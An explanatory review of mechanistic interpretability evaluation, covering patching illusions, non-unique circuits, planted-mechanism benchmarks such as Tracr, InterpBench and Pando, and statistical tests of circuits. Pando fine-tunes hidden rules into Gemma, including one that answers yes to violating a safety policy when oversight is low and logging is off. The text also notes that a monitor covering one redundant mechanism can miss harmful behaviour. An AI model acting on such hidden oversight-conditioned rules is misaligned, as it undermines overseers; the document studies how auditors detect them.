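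Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B that appeared to help it answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. The neurons took nearly the same values on every question, so there is no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Zeroing them removed a constant on which the answer happened to depend, which the usual comparison with random neurons did not reveal.

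### Patching one direction at a time

Researchers also patch single directions in activation space. Let v be a direction of length 1, a the original activation and a′ the activation from another input. The patched activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v.

The patch replaces the part of a that lies along v with its value from the other input and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a v for which the patch changes the output in the intended way. In this search, the proposer can output any direction, and the scorer is the effect of the patch.

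Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose that, in their three-unit network, we patch from an input of 5 into a run with x = 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But h₃, which carries the signal on an ordinary run, has not changed. The output changed because patching along v turned the difference in h₁ between the two inputs into a change in h₂. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output, because h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but is always 0 on real inputs.

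They then found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Wang and colleagues had found that an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this layer that seemed to encode which name came first. The table shows how much three patches reduced the logit difference, with the same comparison for a direction in the residual stream. Values above 100% mean that, after the patch, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

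| What Makelov and colleagues patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply by zero. Copying the whole activation, which should transfer at least as much information, slightly helped the model give the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both comparisons, and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. The researchers also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

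Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* by applying the test for a disconnected part to h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is correct. Changes along h₂ and h₃ can cancel in the output, so part of the h₃ direction is disconnected too. Removing that part takes away 80% of the patch's effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that inputs can make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations, not an illusion.

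Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction switched GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single component that consistently shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant because three such components would be enough to change the answer. A second experiment, in which patches made GPT-2 XL state a wrong fact, is more vulnerable to criticism. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues expect it not to work on others.

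The reply weakens the test for a disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. It is less effective against the comparison with the whole activation. If the MLP layer passes the name's position to the Name Movers, copying the layer's whole activation should also pass it on, unless another part of the layer cancels the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely.

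Tanyel and Ayvaz turned that comparison into a general check by proving that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others move the output the opposite way. Suppose two inputs differ by δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between δ and the gradient has an effect of 1.207, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the activation along the second axis, where the two inputs do not differ. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect and the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the pattern that Makelov and colleagues described.

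The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters, and at 16,489 of them the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. At one word of a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation moved the answer 9% as much as changing the entire input did, while copying only the learned direction moved it 86% as much. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole activation's effect, the learned effects came close to that target, which indicates that most of the excess came from the objective rather than the network.

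Control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, can reveal some spurious findings. In CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, distributed alignment search (DAS) typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Subtracting each method's score on arbitrary labels removes this advantage on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

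However, the size of an effect cannot settle the original dispute. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%), and in their toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. When a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, that is a reason to discount the size of the effect, but researchers still need other evidence to decide whether the model uses the direction, such as which heads write to it.

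### Several explanations that fit equally well

Several rival hypotheses can pass all of these checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

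They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match only if intervening on the neurons always had the same result as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The network has only six hidden neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and the total exaggerates how much they disagree. But the algorithms do differ. For example, a network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from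 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to use their capacity more efficiently.

Yavuz found evidence in pre-trained language models as well, using two-step questions and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. To answer one of the questions, a model has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba before it can give the correct answer, "Scar". When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model switched to "Simba". The same procedure made the models prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to flip the preference. This was more common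 when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

How much it matters that other explanations exist depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to predict or steer a model on a known kind of input can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, even if others would work too. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly on these grounds. The finding that a certain group of neurons can change an answer also remains true even if many other groups can change it.

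Non-uniqueness is a serious problem when someone relies on having found *the* mechanism. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce a harmful behaviour, deleting one may not stop it, and a monitor that covers only one may miss it. Explanations that agree on every tested input can also make different predictions about new ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the case of a company that files a circuit with a regulator as evidence about its model. The study varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so what the company files would depend partly on the analyst's choices.

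If several explanations make the same predictions about one kind of data, collecting more of that data will not distinguish them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recommend more targeted interventions for cases where several mechanisms are each sufficient. For example, when either a or b is sufficient to produce the output of max(a, b), ablating one at a time makes both look irrelevant, however often it is repeated, while ablating them together once shows that they matter.

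## Testing attribution methods on models whose mechanism is known

When several explanations fit a network equally well, researchers have no known answer to check them against unless they built the network. Some researchers therefore build a mechanism into a model, run an attribution method on the model, and compare the result with that mechanism. The comparison is only as reliable as their knowledge of the mechanism, and it is hard to keep that knowledge exact while making the model realistic.

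### Compiling a program into weights

The most exact way to plant a mechanism is to set the model's weights without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that produces transformer weights from short programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, and others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

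One of the programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program sets a variable, is_x, to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere, then averages it over the current and earlier positions. To compile the program, Tracr traces it into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Then it writes out the weight matrices. In the resulting model, one MLP layer computes is_x, one attention head takes the average, and the other two layers do nothing. A method for finding important components should return only the MLP layer and the attention head.

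Trained models are much messier than compiled ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero and that no two features overlap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models use only "hard" attention, in which a head reads from the positions it selects and ignores all others.

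Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss. A compressed sorting model also gave nearly perfect answers, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The original model used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed one apparently used a single number instead. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the model sorted.

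### Training a network to match a program

Gupta and colleagues start from a more ordinary network and train it on the effects of interventions as well as on correct outputs. The basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), assigns each variable in the program to a component of the network. During training, the researchers replace a variable's value in the program with its value from a second input, and replace the assigned component's activation with its activation on that same input. The network is penalized if its output then differs from the program's.

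This leaves a loophole, as an example adapted from Gupta and colleagues shows. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the variable 3x is assigned to component a. The network also has two spare components, b = x and c = −x, and its output is a + b + c + 2. Because b and c cancel, the output is always right and patching a always has the right effect. But patching b alone changes the output. An attribution method that reported b would be correct about the network but wrong according to the answer key.

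Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) prevents components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output by patching them too during training and penalising any change. Gupta and colleagues used it to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs, and one implements a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in six layers of four heads. They trained the 16 main models until patching a circuit component always had the effect the program predicts and patching any other component never changed the answer on validation data. When they left out the strict penalty, components outside the circuit did affect the output.

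Setting components outside the planted circuit to zero (zero ablation) sometimes changes the model's output, although replacing them with their average does not. This happens because SIIT allows those components to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

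They then compared search methods on the 16 models by how well each separated edges in the circuit from edges outside it. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tests edges with real patches and discards those with small effects, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. Its integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, though a test on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

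EAP's poor result may be due more to the InterpBench models than to a weakness in EAP. Gupta and colleagues inspected the models and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. EAP uses the gradient at the original input, so it would perform poorly on such a model even if it worked well on ordinary ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) has since reused 84 of the circuits to test language-model agents.

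### Fine-tuning a rule into a language model

Compiled and SIIT-trained networks are tiny, and each does only one task. The Pando benchmark, from Zhong and colleagues, instead plants a rule in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Each rule answers a yes-or-no question about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. The input describes ten fields, five numeric and five binary.

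The rule is a decision tree whose depth, from 1 to 4, is the number of fields it uses. In one illustrative tree for the safety scenario, the model answers "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. The other seven fields appear in the input but have no effect. Zhong and colleagues train the rule into the weights because a method could simply read a rule in the prompt.

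They fine-tuned on 100,000 examples per model, worded in about 1,000 different ways, and kept only models that got more than 95% of validation cases right. The models come in three versions:

- Some learn only to answer.
- Some also learn to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- Some learn to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

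Twenty models for each combination of depth, version and scenario make 720 in total.

The test measures whether a method helps predict a model's decisions. For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. It then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is how often its answers match the fine-tuned model's.

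### Why the test needs a black-box baseline

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a model's hidden rule may also learn about the rule by talking to the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. If the auditor works out the rule in 80% of cases, and a colleague without the SAE does too, the SAE has contributed nothing. A black-box baseline, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, shows how much an auditor can learn without looking inside the model.

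They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. For the best possible predictor that has seen the labelled examples, the model's explanation and the new input, the tool's output can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the output carries about the model's answer *beyond what the predictor already has*. If the model has truthfully said that it looks only at logging, a tool that points to logging adds no information, so it cannot raise accuracy.

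The bound holds because the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. New evidence can therefore improve its accuracy only by changing its probabilities, and a standard inequality limits the average change based on the amount of information, I. The limit is loose when I is above zero, since about 0.007 bits per prediction would allow a gain of five percentage points.

However, the bound applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 is not one. A tool could help GPT-5.1 by pointing out something an ideal predictor would have inferred from the ten examples, so an improvement over the language-model baseline does not by itself prove that the tool found information unavailable from outside the model.

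### Which tools helped

The table gives the accuracy for the three versions of the models. The last column, for models without explanations, measures whether the fields named in the extracted rule are the right ones. It uses F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. The logit lens converts the residual stream at each layer directly into logits, skipping the later layers.

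| What the predictor received besides ten labelled examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black-box baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Input gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
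| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Nothing, but a program votes over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

The 90% confidence intervals on the accuracies are about ±2 points, so RelP's 4.7-point lead over the baseline is fairly secure. Circuit tracing and SAEs gave no reliable gain. When the model's own explanation was truthful, it was more useful than any tool. The predictors with tools did not see this explanation, so these results do not show whether a tool would help a predictor that already had a truthful explanation.

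The program in the last row doesn't use the model's internals. It generates 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and predicts by majority vote. It has an advantage because it considers only decision trees and the rule is one, but it comes within 2.6 points of RelP on models without explanations and within 0.2 points on models with false ones. Much of RelP's gain in accuracy could therefore come from better reasoning about the same examples.

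The field scores are stronger evidence that RelP adds something new, since it beats the voting program on them by about ten points. The advantage is clearest for complicated rules. At depth 4, Zhong and colleagues found that 81% of the fields named with RelP were correct, against 50% for the baseline, though even with RelP the rule included fewer than half of the fields that mattered. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 60.8% against 57.2%. A depth-4 tree has 15 decision points, each with its own threshold, and the thresholds can't be worked out from the fields alone.

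With only three labelled examples, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about ten points.

### Why gradients helped

To find out what the attribution methods were measuring, Zhong and colleagues used each one to score the five two-valued fields in the car scenario across 80 models. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the planted rule used that field.

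For RelP, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation, and its role in the rule explained another 56%. The figures were 5% and 19% for input gradients, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens mostly measured how strongly the model represents a field such as colour, whether or not that field affects the decision. Across all the models, its score for colour was higher when the rule ignored colour, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to a bias left over from Gemma's original training.

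This fits what the methods compute. The model has to read all ten fields, so its activations contain information about all ten, but gradients are large mainly for the few fields that can change the answer.

Some methods that use gradients still fail. When Zhong and colleagues used gradients to select SAE features, the resulting scores did not distinguish the fields the rule used from those it didn't. The probability that a field scored higher in a model that used it than in one that did not was 50%, no better than chance, compared with 90% for RelP. This may be partly because they planted the rule by fine-tuning Gemma but used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original model. Those SAEs may have no features for what the fine-tuning added. The scores also counted only features whose written descriptions mention the field, so they would miss a useful feature with a poor description.

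Circuit tracing may have been at a disadvantage for a different reason. The fine-tuning changed only the query and value weights of the attention layers, and attribution graphs do not explain where each head attends, which the query weights help determine. Zhong and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### An automated search for a better tool

Pando is also unusually well suited to scoring an automated search, because its planted rules make it possible to check whether a new tool finds the right fields. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the predictor. It built and tested 78 versions over about 25.5 hours, at a cost of about $600. People intervened 22 times, but only to manage the process or offer encouragement.

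The agent started with input gradients and the model's own continuation after "because", which together gave 78.0% accuracy. Within five minutes it had switched to RelP, which added 0.8 points. It later added a comparison of inputs that got "yes" with inputs that got "no", candidate rules that a program built from the highest-scoring fields, and a five-step procedure for checking a rule. A two-line change to the prompt, instructing GPT-5.1 to start with simple rules, added 0.6 points, nearly as much as the switch to RelP. The agent discarded more than 45 other attempts, including ones based on SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, and it never found a new source of information inside the model.

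The table compares its final version with RelP alone. The agent had developed it only on car models without explanations.

| Test models | RelP accuracy | Final accuracy | RelP field F1 | Final field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchase, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Other scenarios, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All scenarios, false explanation | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

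The gain in accuracy shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4 and then 0.8 as the test models become less like the ones the agent worked on. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the car models, although the differences are within the margins of error. Most of the successful changes helped GPT-5.1 use information it already had, and a better black-box predictor might do the same. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may require substantially new methods.

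### Ranking methods without an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which appeared in 2025, mostly uses ordinary trained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its circuit-localisation track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark builds nine circuits of increasing size from the ranking. It patches everything outside the circuit with values from a different prompt and calculates the faithfulness

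f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything patched. If f = 1, the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer equals the whole model's.

MIB summarises the nine values in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that match the model.

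The ranking of attribution methods depends on the measure. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list results for 11 combinations of model and task. EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP on all 11, but on CMD it is better on four, worse on three and tied on four. The highest CPR is EAP-IG's 3.20, for IOI in Gemma-2 2B, which means its circuits favoured the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did. Such a circuit includes parts that help with the task but leaves out parts that work against it, so it is a poor account of what the model does.

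In the shared task, a follow-up competition on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a slower method that learns which edges to prune. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised the CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method's CMD for IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it was 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The MIB leaderboard remains open to new entries.

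Even a perfect faithfulness score is weaker evidence than a match with a planted circuit, because the score shows only that a circuit behaves like the model. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had 85 circuits with perfect outputs, and all of them would get the same score on a faithfulness benchmark.

MIB includes one model whose mechanism is known, the IOI model from InterpBench, and the results on it differ from those on GPT-2 small. The comparison below covers two versions of EAP that differ only in the values they use to replace an activation.

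| Replacement value in EAP | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Value from a different prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The version that uses averages scores about ten times worse on faithfulness, yet it recovers the known circuit slightly better. One likely reason is that MIB tests every circuit by patching in values from a different prompt, which favours methods that choose circuits with the same kind of patch. The two results come from very different models, and a single planted circuit is not enough to rank the methods. But the comparison shows that part of a faithfulness score can reflect agreement between the method and the test.

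A similar problem affects MIB's other track, in which methods look for where a model stores a variable, such as the continent a city is on. One team raised the average success rate of distributed alignment search (DAS) for continents in Llama from 75% to 83% by adding nonlinear steps. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods could find any variable, including one the model does not contain, so the higher score needs further checks.

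### How far the results carry over

Planted mechanisms differ from natural ones, so a method that does well on the first could easily fail on the second. Each InterpBench model has learned one behaviour, whereas a language model has learned thousands that share the same components. Pando's rules depend on a short list of fields stated explicitly in the prompt, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective would have no such list. Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

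Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. reply that failure is still informative, because a tool that cannot find a simple planted rule is unlikely to find a subtle unknown one. This argument is good when the planted rule really is easier for the tool to find, but weaker when planting it has removed something the tool depends on. SIIT may have left too little gradient for EAP to use, and Pando's fine-tuning may have added features that its SAEs were not trained on. Gupta et al. did not test SAEs on InterpBench because they thought the models had too few features for the results to mean much.

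A researcher could test some of these explanations, for example by training a new SAE on a few of Pando's fine-tuned models to see whether the old SAEs caused the failure. If the new one also failed, the case against SAEs for this task would be much stronger.

A method's success must be interpreted with the same care, because the benchmarks' answer keys cover different things. Pando's planted rule specifies which *inputs* affect the decision, but nobody knows which heads and layers of Gemma carry it out. RelP's result on Pando is therefore evidence that it can find the relevant inputs, but little evidence that its scores for internal components are accurate. InterpBench has an answer key for components, but its models are much smaller. Input gradients helped in Pando, while EAP, which also uses gradients, did badly in InterpBench, so researchers who each used only one of the benchmarks could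 have reached opposite conclusions about gradients.

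## Testing a finding when the mechanism is unknown

The mechanisms inside an ordinarily trained model are not known in advance, so a researcher can't check a finding against them directly. The researcher can still work out what else would be true if the finding were right, and test that. Each test can refute only one kind of claim, so a finding can pass several tests and still be wrong.

### Comparison with randomised weights

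In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn their comparison of trained and random networks into a statistical test of whether a finding reflects anything the network learned:

1. Choose a number T that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained model.
2. Build B null models with the same architecture, usually by drawing all the weights again at random.
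3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including the training of any probe, and calculate T each time.
4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained model, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both parts of the fraction keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. It also limits how small p can get. Méloux and colleagues used 20 null models, so their smallest possible p was 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095 and the finding is no longer significant at the usual 0.05. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the standard correction for multiple comparisons would need at least 239 null models.

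The test removed many positive results, including those of the sentiment probes on BERT, although the probes' lead over the random copies grew in later layers. Part-of-speech probes trained on 500 sentences still had a significant advantage over the random copies in the middle layers, but it was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

A third experiment tested the claim that language models represent where places are. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on place names. This time the null models kept the trained token embeddings, and only the later weights were random. The embeddings alone carry some geographic information, so fully random networks would have been too weak a baseline. By the final layers, probes on the trained model were clearly more accurate than probes on the null models, which is evidence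 that the trained layers add spatial information to what the embeddings supply.

The choice of null model therefore determines which claim is tested. Comparison with a model whose weights are all random tests whether training produced the information, while comparison with a model that has trained embeddings and random layers tests whether the layers contribute to it. Neither tests whether the model uses the information. Méloux and colleagues themselves call comparison with a randomized model "a very low bar".

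### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit search always returns something, and a large enough part of a model will often reproduce much of its behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore compared published circuits with random ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had a set number of edges. They tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits built this way. To pass with a sample of 100 random circuits, it has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

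The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit passed the test even when the random circuits had 90% of the whole model's edges. So did a circuit for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. This rules out luck as the explanation for the two circuits' faithfulness. But the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit missing 10% of the edges will usually be missing one that the task needs.

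Shi and colleagues also removed each circuit from the model and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from edges outside the published circuit, removing the published circuit did more damage in all four cases: the IOI and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, and two circuits from other small models. However, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This happened only when they replaced activations with values from a matched prompt, not when they set activations to zero. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not enough alone to judge the circuit's quality well.

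### Repeating the analysis

Most circuit searches average each edge's score over a sample of prompts and keep the edges with high averages. If another sample gives a different list of edges, the list partly reflects which prompts were sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the lists change for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and related methods.

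They mainly used the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, ran the full search on the new sample, and did this 100 times. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 72 in common have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

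| What changed between runs | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The figures are averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The rows are not fully comparable, because the paraphrases did not cover subject–verb agreement, where the circuits in one of the Llama models were wrong roughly three quarters of the time. The order of the first two rows is also surprising, because new samples should change an average about as much as resampling the old sample does, if they are the same size. Some other difference between the two experiments probably contributed.

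Part of the instability comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often around half the mean. For the estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Because a cutoff determines which edges are included, small changes in the averages then produce different circuits.

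The method's settings also affected which edges it found. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges. Another, which took medians instead of sums and patched with values from a different prompt instead of averages, returned 10. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts. The IOI results for the same model are less informative because those circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, gave the wrong answer on at least 69% of prompts.

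Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share about 89 edges to reach that level. A lower overlap refutes the claim that this exact set of edges belongs to the model, but not a claim about the strongest edges. The measure counts all edges equally, so overlap would be low if the strongest edges stayed the same while the weaker ones changed. A high overlap doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a biased edge score can select the same wrong edges every time.

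### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to test their IOI circuit. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when everything outside X, a part of the model, is ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M). Failure refutes the claim that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). Failure refutes the claim that the circuit includes everything the model can use for the task.
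- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F(C). Failure refutes the claim that every component plays a part.

The function max(a, b), with a = b = 1, shows that a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A circuit that contains only a is perfectly faithful, because it outputs 1, as the model does. But removing a from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit's output to 0 while the model's stays at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding b makes it complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because b affects the output once a is removed.

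Similarly, the simpler of the two IOI circuits, which leaves out the Backup Name Movers, was more faithful but less complete than the other. Even the fuller circuit failed the completeness test for the worst choices of K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so a circuit that passes has passed only for the sets that someone tried.

Shi and colleagues tested a stricter version of minimality. They removed one edge at a time and compared the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path, which they had added to the circuit and assumed to be useless. The IOI circuit failed. About 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness, as could about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit. But in the max(a, b) example, b would fail this test even though the circuit needs it to be complete. Some of the removable IOI edges may therefore be backups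 rather than mistakes.

Of the other two strict tests, the equivalence test requires the circuit to outscore the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. It ignores how large the gap is, so a circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 lower than the model's on every prompt would fail. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the score of what remains to be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.

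The IOI and greater-than circuits failed both. Two circuits in compiled Tracr models, where the mechanism is known, passed all three strict tests. Of the two circuits from small trained models, one passed independence and minimality and the other passed only minimality. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test finds no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

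### Testing what a component carries

Even a perfect score on every circuit test would not show what the components do. Two kinds of intervention can test this directly. Both start from a hypothesis about which variable a component carries, and the hypothesis predicts the effect of replacing the component's activation with one from another input.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that suits both. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons, g, carries only the result for the first pair.

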